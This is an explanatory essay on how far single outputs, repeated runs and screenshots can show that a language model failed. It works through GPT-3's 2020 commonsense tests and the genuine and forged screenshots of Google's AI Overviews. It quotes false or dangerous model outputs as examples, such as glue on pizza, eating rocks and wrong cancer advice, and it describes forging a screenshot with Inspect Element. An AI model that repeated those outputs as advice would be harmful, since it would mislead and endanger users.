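# Single outputs, repeated runs and screenshots as evidence that a language model has failed

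## How a model produces an output, and the objections to a single bad one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. People then type a request (the prompt), usually in a chat window, and read the text it returns (the output, or completion). Most outputs are unremarkable, but some are false, abusive or dangerous, and people publish these, often as screenshots, to show that a model or the company behind it has failed.

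Language models normally select their words partly at random, so two people who type the same prompt will often get different answers. A reader who tries to check a published failure may well see nothing wrong. The developer can then doubt the screenshot, and the person who published it may be unable to reproduce the answer.

### One token at a time

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a fixed list of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. At each step it computes a score for every token on the list, given all the text so far. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and starts again with the longer text. The formula for the probabilities, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out in a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, is

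$$p_i = \frac{\exp(l_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j/T)}$$

Here $l_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The sum runs over the whole list, so the probabilities add up to one. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

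Suppose that at some step only two tokens are in play, a harmless one with a score of 5 and a bad one with a score of 0. At temperature 1 the bad token has a probability of $1/(e^5+1)$, or about 0.7%. At temperature 0.5 the division by $T$ doubles the gap to 10, and the probability drops to about 0.005%, roughly one run in 22,000. At temperature 2 the gap shrinks to 2.5 and the probability rises to 7.6%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token, and the bad one has no chance at all. (That is the theory; in practice outputs can vary even at zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.)

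Hydari and Iqbal give a slightly more complex example, a customer-service system whose next token determines how it handles a refund request. Looking up the order scores 2.5, passing the case to a human 1.35, asking a question 1.0, and refusing the request −1.0. With these scores fixed, the chance of a refusal is 0.1% at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2.

The software then selects a token at random according to the model's probabilities. This step is called sampling, and Aboulalaâ remarks that most accounts leave it out. The software generates a number between 0 and 1 and looks up where it falls when the probabilities are laid end to end. In the two-token example at temperature 1, the harmless token covers the stretch from 0 to about 0.993 and the bad token covers the rest. A draw of 0.42 gives the harmless token and a draw of 0.997 gives the bad one, even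 if nothing else differs between the two runs. The selected token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one unlucky draw near the beginning can change everything after it.

The formula gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero, but many systems discard the least likely tokens before the draw, keeping only the top few dozen or only enough to cover, say, 90% of the probability. The discarded tokens then have a probability of exactly zero at that step. A bad output can also be a likely one. Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct, and that nothing in the basic training objective refers to the world. If the bad token in the example had scored 5 above its rival instead of 5 below, it would have come up in more than 99% of runs, and in every run at temperature zero.

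The "random" numbers come from an algorithm that determines the whole sequence from a starting number, the seed. The output will therefore be the same if the seed, model, text and settings are the same and the software does its arithmetic in the same way. Hydari and Iqbal provide a demonstration that loads two separate copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and gives both the same seed. Both copies still sample, but they should produce identical sequences of tokens.

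Outsiders seldom have that control over a commercial service. OpenAI has offered programmers a seed setting but promised only its "best effort" at repeatable outputs. Microsoft offers the same setting and warns that some variation remains even when the seed matches. Users can't always control the temperature either. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sets.

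### What else goes into the output

The visible prompt is only part of the text that the model continues. The rest can include:

- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the developer or the operator of the service puts in front of every conversation
- the user's own custom instructions, and any saved memory of earlier conversations
- earlier turns of the same conversation
- search results or documents that the service has fetched

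Hidden context is any text given to the model that shaped an output but does not appear with it. The model version and sampling settings, which are not text, also affect the output, and a screenshot seldom records them reliably.

Hidden context can matter far more than luck. If an earlier message, now scrolled out of sight, had raised the bad token's score from 0 to 4 in the two-token example, the gap would be 1, and the bad token would come up 27% of the time at temperature 1. A sceptic who typed only the last message into a fresh window would get it just 0.7% of the time. That is a different experiment, so not seeing the bad token there is little evidence about the original conversation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that even innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer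 by several orders of magnitude.

### Three claims that one output might support

The quantity in dispute is the failure probability, the chance that one run of a given prompt, in a given context and with given settings, produces the failure. "The failure" means a class of texts, such as every answer that recommends a dangerous dose, however it is worded. Someone has to decide which texts belong to the class before anyone can count failures.

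The weakest claim is that the failure happened at least once. One genuine output establishes this, even if every later run is clean. It refutes "the model never does this", because it shows that the failure probability was above zero in at least one context, but it doesn't refute weaker claims, such as "the model rarely does this".

A claim about the rate goes further: the failure happens in one run out of a hundred, or out of a million. This is the claim that can refute "rarely", once somebody has said what "rarely" means. It needs a count of failures and also the number of attempts, meaning all the runs from which the published failure came, including those that showed nothing. A screenshot supplies the first number, which is one, and usually leaves out the second. If someone ran a prompt once, for the first time, and got the failure, that would be a real reason to doubt a rate of one in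 a million. Published failures seldom arrive that way. They come out of an enormous pool of use, and at a million runs a day a one-in-a-million failure turns up about once a day on average. A very reliable model with many users will therefore still yield a steady supply of authentic bad screenshots. (For some harms one in a million may be too many, but that is an argument about what to tolerate, and the screenshot does not settle it.)

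Finally, someone may claim that the failure happens whenever certain conditions hold. With a random system, "whenever" has to mean "with high probability each time". This claim can answer the objection that "it does not happen in ordinary use", but only if the conditions are ordinary: default settings, a new conversation, and a question that a customer might well ask. Supporting the claim takes the complete context, and preferably runs both with and without the suspected condition. An output whose hidden context is missing is not enough. The full context may also help the developer. If the failure appears reliably after forty messages of determined coaxing and not otherwise, the conditional claim is true but does not refute the objection.

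### The five objections

Developers and sceptics answer a published failure in five standard ways.

- Someone faked it: the text came from an image editor or an altered web page, and the model never produced it.
- Someone cropped it: the output is real, but the published part leaves out text that would explain it.
- The user provoked it: somebody set out to get a bad answer and steered the model until one came.
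- It was a fluke: the output is real and the prompt was fair, but almost every other run goes well.
- The developer has since fixed it: whatever the old version did, the version now in service does not do it.

People often raise several of these objections at once, though not all of them are compatible. Only those who say the output was faked are disputing that the failure happened at least once. Anyone who calls it a fluke accepts that it is genuine, and so can no longer claim that the model never fails this way. Objections about cropping and provocation both concern the conditions that produced the output, and a full transcript (the text of the whole conversation, in order) would do much to settle either.

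Calling a bad output a fluke is a claim about how often the model fails, and it needs a count just as much as the accusation did. The developer is usually in the best position to supply one, because it can run the model as often as it likes with the original settings. A claim that the failure has been fixed is harder to check from outside than it looks. If the model fails 0.7% of the time, ten new tries will all come out clean more than nine times in ten, even if the developer has changed nothing. Clean retries therefore do little to distinguish a successful repair from a rare failure that nobody has touched.

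### Popper's rule, and what there is to reproduce

The fluke objection has a precedent in Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934). Popper argues that no number of observations can prove a universal statement, but a single observation can contradict one. By logic alone, then, one real screenshot can refute the claim that a model never produces a certain output. But in section 22, Popper adds that scientists need more than a contradiction to reject a theory, because "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". They should reject it only when they discover a reproducible effect that refutes it.

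Popper's reason, given in section 8, is that other people can test an effect only if they can produce it themselves. He calls an effect "occult" if its discoverer can give no instructions for reproducing it, and says no serious physicist would publish one as a discovery. Section 68 has an example close to the case of the screenshot. The molecules of a gas might, by an immense coincidence, all move for a moment into one part of their container. A physicist who saw this could not make it happen again, and so could never decide what had occurred or rule out a mistake in the observation.

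The reply to the sceptic is that a random system's failure should be reproduced as a rate, not as an exact text. Somebody else should be able to run the same prompt many times, in the same context and with the same settings, and find that the failure turns up about as often, even if the wording differs each time. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has less than one chance in a billion of returning word for word. If that made a bad answer a fluke, every good answer would be a fluke too. Hydari and Iqbal similarly advise companies that use these systems to measure behaviour over many runs where they expect it to vary, since one run is often insufficient.

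Popper can be read as supporting the objection to relying on a single bad output. Sections 65 to 68 deal with statements of probability, which strictly speaking no single observation can contradict, however improbable it is. Physicists nevertheless reject such statements. According to Popper, they can do so by treating a probability estimate as falsified when they find deviations from it that they can reproduce. By this standard, one screenshot would not falsify the claim that a model "fails less than once in a million runs", but independent testers would falsify it if they kept finding seven failures in a thousand runs.

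The objection to relying on a single output seems right for claims about rates, but one output is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something, provided the output is genuine. Popper knew that a defender can always save a theory by doubting the observer, even by calling the experimenter a liar. He proposed a rule that when others can test an experiment, they must either accept it or reject it on the basis of counter-experiments. Under that rule, a developer who dismisses an output as faked or a fluke would have to run the model itself to support that claim.

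Sometimes nobody can do the repeated runs because the developer has withdrawn that version of the model. Popper discusses a similar problem in a footnote to section 22. A colleague had asked how often an effect must recur to count as reproducible, and Popper answered "in some cases not even once". Suppose someone reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, contradicting the theory that all ravens are black, but the birds die before a doubter arrives. The report was still testable in principle, and the doubter can form an opinion by examining witnesses and documents. Similarly, what a checker can conclude about a withdrawn model depends on who kept a record of the conversation and whether anyone could have altered it.

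## The 2020 dispute over GPT-3's wrong answers

In the summer of 2020, people argued publicly about what a handful of bad outputs could prove about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced that May. The two sides disagreed about whether a wrong answer counts against the model or against the person who wrote the prompt. That question still matters, although newer models replaced GPT-3 years ago. Unlike a present-day chatbot, GPT-3 had been trained to continue text, with no further training to answer questions or follow instructions.

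The critics were Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, both of New York University. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis (2020) printed six everyday situations that GPT-3 had continued absurdly. In one, a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the story then turns to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. They concluded that the model has only "the dimmest sense" of what words mean and that its output can't be trusted.

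### The 157 tests

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had it, ran the prompts for them. Marcus and Davis then posted all 157 results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They had graded the outputs themselves, counting 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" outputs. A recount of the list gives the same totals.

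Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt once at temperature 0 and once at settings he preferred. Those were a temperature of 0.7, a cut-off that kept only the tokens covering the top 90% of the probability, and a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. The results differed a good deal:

| Setting | Success | Failure | Flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 48 | 29 | 5 | 82 |
| Summers-Stay's settings | 23 | 41 | 11 | 75 |

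GPT-3 succeeded at both settings in 18 of the 75 pairs and failed at both in 21. In another 22, it succeeded at one setting and failed outright at the other. The remaining 14 pairs each include at least one "flawed" output. For the 22 split pairs, nearly three in ten, a critic and a defender could have published genuine outputs that supported opposite conclusions.

Two of the six prompts that the article reported as failures had succeeded at the other setting. One was about getting a dining table through a narrow doorway. GPT-3's answer in the article was to saw the door in half, but at the other setting its answer was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis graded a success. The cigarette prompt also succeeded at the other setting, with an answer in which the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. The article printed only the failures, though it linked to the full list.

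The failure rate of 45% says very little about GPT-3 in general, and Marcus and Davis said so. They had designed the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them beforehand on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt to which the game gave a reasonable answer. They kept no record of what they dropped, so nobody can recover the number of attempts. The posted list discloses all this and calls its own totals "essentially meaningless", but the article never mentions the pre-testing. (Litigants choose their examples too, and are often less open about it.)

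Grading was also inconsistent. Marcus and Davis passed one run and failed another of a story about children, a bear and a leaking tent, although both runs got the tent right and then added an empty remark about what the story meant.

### Grape juice, before and after rewording

In the most disputed prompt, which is written in the second person, you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, and sniff it, but you have a cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty. The prompt seems to have ended with the words "So you", since the posted outputs begin to differ there. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that you drink it, then added "You are now dead."

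Summers-Stay ran two versions of the prompt at both settings, the final one and an earlier one that was missing the first "juice" by mistake. All four outputs treated the mixture as suspect, so the wrong answer was not an unlucky draw. In the others, you die again, you get very sick a few days later, or your brother catches you drinking and gives you a look.

Marcus and Davis themselves supplied a rewording that got the right answer. The new prompt begins with a statement that some of the actions to follow have serious consequences while others are perfectly fine, and that the task is to identify the dangerous mixtures. It then gives the same story, this time including the drinking, and two options, (a) a dangerous mixture and (b) a safe one. It ends with "The correct answer is:", and GPT-3 picked the safe mixture.

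One explanation is that the rewording indicated what kind of text GPT-3 was continuing. A story that dwells on a mistaken ingredient and a blocked nose sounds like a story about poison, because an author would probably not mention the cold unless it mattered. On this view, "You are now dead" is a reasonable guess about the plot and doesn't show what GPT-3 had learned about grape juice.

Marcus and Davis had a different explanation, that GPT-3 was stitching together phrases that often occur together. Their own list contains good evidence for this, though the article doesn't use it. Summers-Stay reran the story, replacing the grape juice with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in turn. At temperature 0, all three versions ended with you in hospital and counted as successes. Since harmless grape juice led to an even worse ending, those successes look like a stock ending that happened to fit.

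The reworded prompt is also inconclusive because it offers two options, so a random guess would be right half the time. An obvious check was to put bleach into the reworded prompt and see whether the answer changed, but neither the article nor the list includes such a run.

### Branwen's principle

The best-known reply came from Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher who had early access to GPT-3 and had spent weeks experimenting with it. He had tweeted the principle behind his reply a month before the article appeared: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (quoted in a MetaFilter discussion, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, 2020). Branwen added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. Arram Sabeti, another early user, made the same point that July in his post *GPT-3* (2020),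 writing that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

On this reasoning, saying that a model can do a task means that some prompt, with some settings, gets it to do the task. One success is enough to establish that, but a failure rules out only one prompt at one setting.

Branwen had many cases in which small changes to a prompt mattered. For example, adding commas to long numbers often corrected GPT-3's arithmetic. The list that Marcus and Davis posted includes a similar case, a prompt about jury selection that asks, in effect, for 60 minus 38. GPT-3 answered twelve on the first attempt, when the prompt accidentally ended with a blank space, and 22 when the space was removed. Both runs were at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the difference, and a reader of a screenshot would not have seen the space.

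The other part of the reply concerned settings. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a July 2020 online discussion of amateur GPT-3 experiments, had already pointed out that temperature 0, which seems like the fairest way to get a model's best answer, can return a wrong answer every time even when a different method would nearly always return the right one. The alternative, which people called ranking or "best of", is to generate several complete outputs and keep the one to which the model assigns the highest total probability.

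Suppose the most likely first token has a probability of 0.6 and leads to many different wrong answers, each with at most a 0.3 chance of following it. No single wrong answer then has a total probability above 0.18. The only other possible first token has a probability of 0.4 and leads to the right answer 90% of the time, so the right answer has a total probability of 0.36. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more likely first token and is always wrong. At temperature 1, it is right 36% of the time. If the software draws 20 outputs at temperature 1, the chance that none of them is right is only about 1 in 7,500. If it then keeps the most probable output, it will almost certainly keep the right answer, which is more probable than any other.

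It is unclear how much this excuses GPT-3's results on the 157 tests. Neither of Summers-Stay's settings included ranking, so the commenter's point applies to both. But temperature 0 did much better on these prompts than sampling did, and 21 prompts failed at both settings.

### What the critics could answer

Marcus and Davis had expected the point about rewording and answered in the article that a user cannot know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. They could recognise the good grape juice prompt only because they already knew that grape juice is safe. Someone who didn't know would have seen "You are now dead" from one prompt and "safe" from another, and could not have told which was right.

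A defender of the principle could respond that this answer changes the subject from what a model can do to what it does in use.

That response is fair, but it concedes much of the article's case. A model that can answer correctly but often doesn't is unreliable, and unreliability was half of what the article alleged. The principle doesn't rebut that half, which is about how often the model fails under ordinary prompts.

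Selection can also flatter a model. If each run has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that is wrong nine times in ten will produce at least one right answer in 88% of batches of 20 answers. Five random guesses at a two-option question will include a correct one 97% of the time. So a single success proves ability only if guessing was unlikely to produce it, and a reader needs to know the number of attempts to judge that.

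Ranking uses only the model's own probabilities, so it can help a user who doesn't know the answer, though the user must pay for every output. But a person who reads 20 outputs and publishes the correct one is supplying knowledge that the model may lack.

Critics also select which outputs to report. Davis acknowledged this in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), describing the results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He had left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 gave the right answer, all of them on one story about two children and a cat.

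Taken strictly, Branwen's principle also means that no amount of testing could show that a model lacks an ability, because there is always another prompt to try. In practice he asked only that critics try several prompts and settings, and look at where the outputs went wrong, before concluding that a model couldn't do something. Failure after a serious search of that kind, which would take more than one run at each of two settings, is decent evidence of inability, though not proof.

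### The same questions on newer models

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in which critics list a model's failures and a bigger model soon fixes them. He tried six of the article's prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and got four right answers, one questionable answer and one wrong answer.

Davis and Marcus (2022) objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. In the 2020 list, 18 of the 41 prompts that failed at Summers-Stay's settings succeeded at temperature 0. Retesting only those 41 would have made GPT-3 appear to have improved greatly, even though it was the same model in the same month.

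Davis and Marcus reran all 80 prompts once each at temperature 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed outputs, a success rate of 50%, up from 45% two years earlier. The errors had become subtler and the outputs strayed less, but some answers had got worse. When the prompt was to count the frogs on a log after two left and three joined, GPT-3's answer was seven in 2020, which was correct, but five in 2022. On the grape juice prompt, Alexander had received a clearly correct answer, while Davis and Marcus, using the same model version, got the answer that the drink wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, which they graded as flawed.

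The 2022 model is also obsolete, and current models easily handle everyday questions like these. Davis moved on to harder material. *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists his tests of GPT-4 on mathematics and science problems in 2023, and of OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024.

### When the claim is "never"

Under Branwen's principle, bad outputs can't disprove a claim that a model can do something. Many disputes about failure involve a different kind of claim, that a model never does something harmful. A single bad output disproves that claim, but good outputs can't prove it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made much the same point about ordinary software when he said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

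GPT-3's answers to another of the 2020 prompts can serve as either kind of evidence. In the prompt, someone has emptied dishwashing detergent onto a sack of flour that you need for baking. At both settings, GPT-3 had you dig through the detergent to get to the flour. These outputs are weak evidence that the model could not work out that the flour was spoiled, since a better prompt might have drawn out the right answer. But if OpenAI had promised that GPT-3 would never write a story in which someone treats contaminated flour as usable, either output would have refuted the promise, even if reworded prompts had produced a hundred sensible answers.

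Luck also matters differently in the two cases. People infer a model's knowledge from its output, and a lucky guess doesn't support that inference. An abusive message is still abusive if it came up by chance, and the person who received it has still read it, regardless of what the model understands.

"You used the wrong prompt" is therefore a good reply to the claim that a model can't do arithmetic, but a poor one to evidence that it can produce a threat. How often the threat appears does depend heavily on wording, so the objection is relevant to claims about frequency. A critic who tried fifty prompts to get one threat should report that number, as should a defender who tried fifty to get one right answer.

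## Real and faked screenshots of Google's AI Overviews

Nobody seems to have accused Marcus and Davis of inventing GPT-3's answers. Four years later, Google had to respond to a mixture of real and invented answers attributed to its AI Overviews feature. Most people saw these answers only as screenshots. AI Overviews puts a language model's summary above the ordinary search results, and Google released it to all users in the United States on 14 May 2024. The search engine first finds web pages on the subject, and the model then writes a summary with links to some of them. The text the model takes from those pages is hidden context, and it changes as the web changes.

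### The viral answers

On 22 May, an X user posted an overview that recommended using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The post had over 106,000 likes within two days, according to Know Your Meme's *Google Search AI Overviews / Gemini AI Overview*. The suggestion came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Another overview recommended eating at least one rock a day for vitamins and minerals, advice that came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

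Journalists confirmed several of the bad answers by searching for themselves. For NBC News' *Glue on pizza?*, reporters asked how many feet an elephant has and got the answer "two". They also reproduced a viral overview that called Barack Obama the first Muslim president, and Google conceded that the overview broke its policies. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* that he had also received the advice about rocks. Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem with training* consists of screenshots that its author took between 15 and 25 May.

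Other images were jokes. On 23 May, someone posted an image of an overview saying that dogs can safely be left in cars, and it got over 51,000 likes in a day. Know Your Meme lists it with the glue answer as one of the feature's mistakes, but Google later said that no such overview had ever appeared. Newton thought the fakes hardly mattered, because a search engine that recommends eating rocks makes nearly any screenshot plausible. That explains why people believed the fakes, but each one exposed also helped Google by giving people a reason to doubt the real screenshots.

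### The bridge

The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) originally treated a faked screenshot as a real result. The screenshot showed a search for "I'm feeling depressed" and an overview that passed on a Reddit user's suggestion of jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. The newspaper corrected the article on 24 May, citing a Google spokeswoman who said that the result was faked and had never appeared.

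X lets users attach corrections to posts through Community Notes, formerly called Birdwatch, and two volunteers wrote notes about the image's origin. In Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), an anonymous volunteer wrote that the person who first posted the image had altered it. Another volunteer, whose note is in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), named a particular user and said the image was made with a web browser's "Inspect Element" function. Both cited only the Times article, whose correction mentions neither a culprit nor a method. Their account is plausible, but neither note includes a confession or an unaltered copy of the page. The main public evidence that the image was fake is therefore Google's denial.

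The Times appears to be the only outlet that corrected the story. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza* repeated it with a warning that the site couldn't verify the posts. The New Daily (2024), an Australian news site, presented the bridge answer as real on 28 May, four days after the correction. Quartz and Tangermann, a writer at Futurism, also presented it as real, in articles about the statement in which Google denied it.

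### Google's statement of 30 May

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that statement, which Google published as *AI Overviews*. She admitted that the answers about rocks and glue were real, and said that the system had misread a web page in a small number of cases. She blamed the rocks answer on a "data void", a subject with hardly any serious material. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and one of the few pages on the subject was a geological software company's copy of the Onion article.

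This explanation makes the rocks answer seem less like a chance result of sampling. If the search engine keeps giving the model the same satirical article, the model will probably keep repeating it, and Newton was able to get the answer himself. Reid's better defence was that the question was unusual. That defence holds for the question about rocks, but Newton pointed out that people ordinarily ask Google about presidents, or how to get cheese to stick to pizza.

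Reid also wrote that people had circulated fake answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. "Those AI Overviews never appeared," she wrote. A volunteer on X had already called the smoking image altered, in a note that Birdwatch Archive preserves. The note links only to health advice against smoking in pregnancy, which shows that the answer was wrong but not whether Google gave it.

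Google would need a record of what it had shown users to know that an overview never appeared. Failing to reproduce the answer would not be enough. Lara Levin, the spokeswoman, had told the Times about examples that "were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Reid's statement has no separate category for the ones Google couldn't reproduce, and she didn't explain how the company had checked.

The only rate Reid gave was for content policy violations, which Google had found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This is much narrower than an error rate, because the policies cover harmful, obscene or similarly objectionable content, and an overview that gives an elephant two feet probably doesn't violate them. One unique query may also cover thousands of searches with different answers, and Google can count only the violations it finds. On accuracy, Reid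 said only that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older feature that shows an extract from a web page, and she gave no figure for either.

By then Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It had improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire, and restricted forum material that could mislead. It had also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they weren't helping, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions.

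### What a repeated search can show

Reid encouraged anyone who saw the fake screenshots to "do a search themselves to check". A search that returns the same bad answer is strong evidence that the screenshot was real. A search that doesn't return it is much weaker evidence that the screenshot was fake, partly because the changes listed in the same statement may have removed the bad answer after the screenshot was taken.

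The clearest example is the glue answer, which Google had already removed when NBC searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". Anyone who followed Reid's advice then could have concluded that a genuine screenshot was fake. Newton could no longer get the answer about rocks by the time he published his article. Business Insider reported that Google was "taking swift action" to remove overviews on certain queries, so the most famous errors were among the most likely to be removed.

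Less famous answers disappeared too. The newsletter Indicator searched on 23 May for advice on "mewing", a tongue exercise that supposedly improves the jawline, and recorded the date, browser and device. Some days later, not all of the results could be reproduced. A Times reporter then tried six queries that Google had used to show off the feature, and only one still produced an overview, according to a June article in the AI Incident Database. The reporter noted that results might vary by user and location. Fortune (2024) reported that the share of searches with an overview had fallen from 84% to 15%, which Google disputed. It also reported that the glue answer still sometimes came up in June.

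A little arithmetic shows how weak a clean result can be. Suppose the screenshot is real. Let $r$ be the chance that the company has since removed the answer, and $p$ the failure probability if it hasn't. The chance that $n$ independent searches all come out clean is

$$r + (1-r)(1-p)^n$$

If the screenshot is fake, repeated searches will almost certainly not show the bad answer. A real bad answer might appear in 30% of runs. If the company has certainly not removed it, there is only a 17% chance that five searches all miss it, so five misses multiply the odds of a fake by about six. If there is an even chance that the company has removed the answer ($r = 1/2$), that 17% becomes 58%, and five misses multiply the odds by only 1.7. Even a thousand misses would not raise that factor above two.

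A match between a screenshot and a later search can occasionally mislead as well, because overviews draw on the live web. In 2026, the BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists, which he claimed to have won. A day later, a Google overview ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Someone who faked a screenshot could presumably publish a similar post to get Google to repeat the faked answer. A match is therefore most convincing soon after the screenshot appears, before anyone has had time to put the answer on the web.

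### Making a fake, and catching one

Faking an overview in a browser takes about a minute and no image-editing skill. The user runs a real search, right-clicks on the overview, chooses "Inspect" to open the page's code, and types new words over the old ones. The browser immediately shows the invented text in Google's fonts and colours, with Google's links around it, and the user takes a screenshot. The edit changes only the user's copy of the page, so the real text returns when the page reloads.

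The resulting image accurately shows what was on the screen, so experts who look for signs of tampering, such as mismatched fonts or pasted areas, will find none. They are more likely to detect a fake made in an image editor, although a careful forger can avoid obvious mistakes there too.

A screen recording is harder to fake if it begins with an empty search box and shows the user typing the query, getting the answer and reloading the page. But a genuine answer may change when the page reloads, and a determined forger can install a browser extension that rewrites the page every time.

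A web archive fetches pages with its own computers, so a forger can't alter the archived copy by editing the page in a browser. This makes the copy excellent evidence of what an ordinary web page said. An archived search page with the bad answer would also prove that Google gave it. But Google may generate a new overview for the archive or show none, so a copy without the bad answer doesn't prove that a screenshot was faked, and neither does any other search that fails to reproduce it.

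The most useful check in May 2024 came from NBC's reporters and Newton, who had no part in the original posts and ran the searches on their own devices. Their reports would have been more useful if they had said how many attempts they made. A copy of a conversation on the provider's own site, such as the shared link to Gemini's "please die" message, can also show that the conversation took place, because editing a page in a browser cannot produce such a copy.

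Google's logs would be the best evidence if they record the text of each overview along with the query and the time. Investigators could use them to identify a fake even if the real answer varied from run to run, and to confirm a real answer after it was removed. However, Google controls the logs and is also the company being accused. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

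### The Guardian's health investigation

In January 2026, Google defended itself by objecting that screenshots had been cropped, not that they had been faked. The Guardian's *Google AI Summaries Place People at Risk with Misleading Health Advice* (2026) described several overviews that health charities had called wrong or dangerous. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that patients who followed it might become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. Another listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. A third gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.

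Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but did not accuse anyone of forging them. It added that, from what it could assess, the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice.

Cropping a screenshot can change what an answer seems to recommend. One of the overviews from May 2024 told users in bold type to clean a washing machine with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", which give off chlorine gas when mixed. Smaller type underneath told them to use one and then the other. An image of the bold line alone would misrepresent the instructions, though the full version didn't give clear safety advice either.

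Cropping could matter more for some of the Guardian's examples than for others. The claim that a pap test detects vaginal cancer is false, and only a retraction elsewhere in the overview could have corrected it. Advice to see a doctor might have made the error less harmful, but wouldn't have corrected it. The advice about fat could look different if the missing text had limited it to another disease of the pancreas. The complaint about the liver ranges is the most vulnerable to Google's objection, because it was mainly about missing context, which a crop could have removed. Google could have answered any of these complaints by publishing the full overview and pointing to the sentence that changed the meaning of the quoted part.

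An incomplete screenshot may also accurately show what a user sees. Overviews can open shortened, with a button to show the rest, so an image of the first screen leaves out text that many readers would never reach. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a later Guardian investigation by Gregory, reported that Google was playing down the warnings that its medical advice might be wrong. A warning at the bottom of the full text does little good if few people read that far.

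Checking an AI Overview by repeating the search was no easier than in 2024. Athena Lamnisos, the chief executive of the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, told *The Guardian* that "the exact same search" had produced a different response each time, drawn from different sources. Search Engine Journal points out that this makes it harder for people to verify what they saw. But Lamnisos saw the variation itself as a fault, since the medical advice a woman gets shouldn't depend on when she searches.

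Google then removed the overviews for two of the liver queries, and when Gizmodo tried them soon afterwards, it got only extracts from web pages. According to The Independent, slight rewordings such as "lft reference range" still produced overviews. A sceptic who typed the original question would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though patients who phrased it differently might still have received the misleading numbers. The removal wasn't an admission of error. Google defended the overall reliability of its overviews and said that its own clinicians assessed disputed cases, according to Observatorio Global's *Google removes some of its AI summaries*.

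### Oumi's accuracy test

The Guardian's examples show that some health overviews were wrong, but not how often. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested overviews on SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of difficult factual questions with known answers. The Times published the results in 2026, and the Miami Herald reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran 4,326 searches in each of two rounds. Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Google's Gemini 2 model, and 91% in February 2026, when they used Gemini 3.

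Oumi's software ran each search in an automated browser, opened the full overview, took a screenshot and converted the image to text. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then judged whether the answer was correct, and Oumi's own model compared each claim with the cited sources. Objections about faked or cropped screenshots have little force against this test, because no user selected or cropped the images and the questions were fixed before anyone saw the answers.

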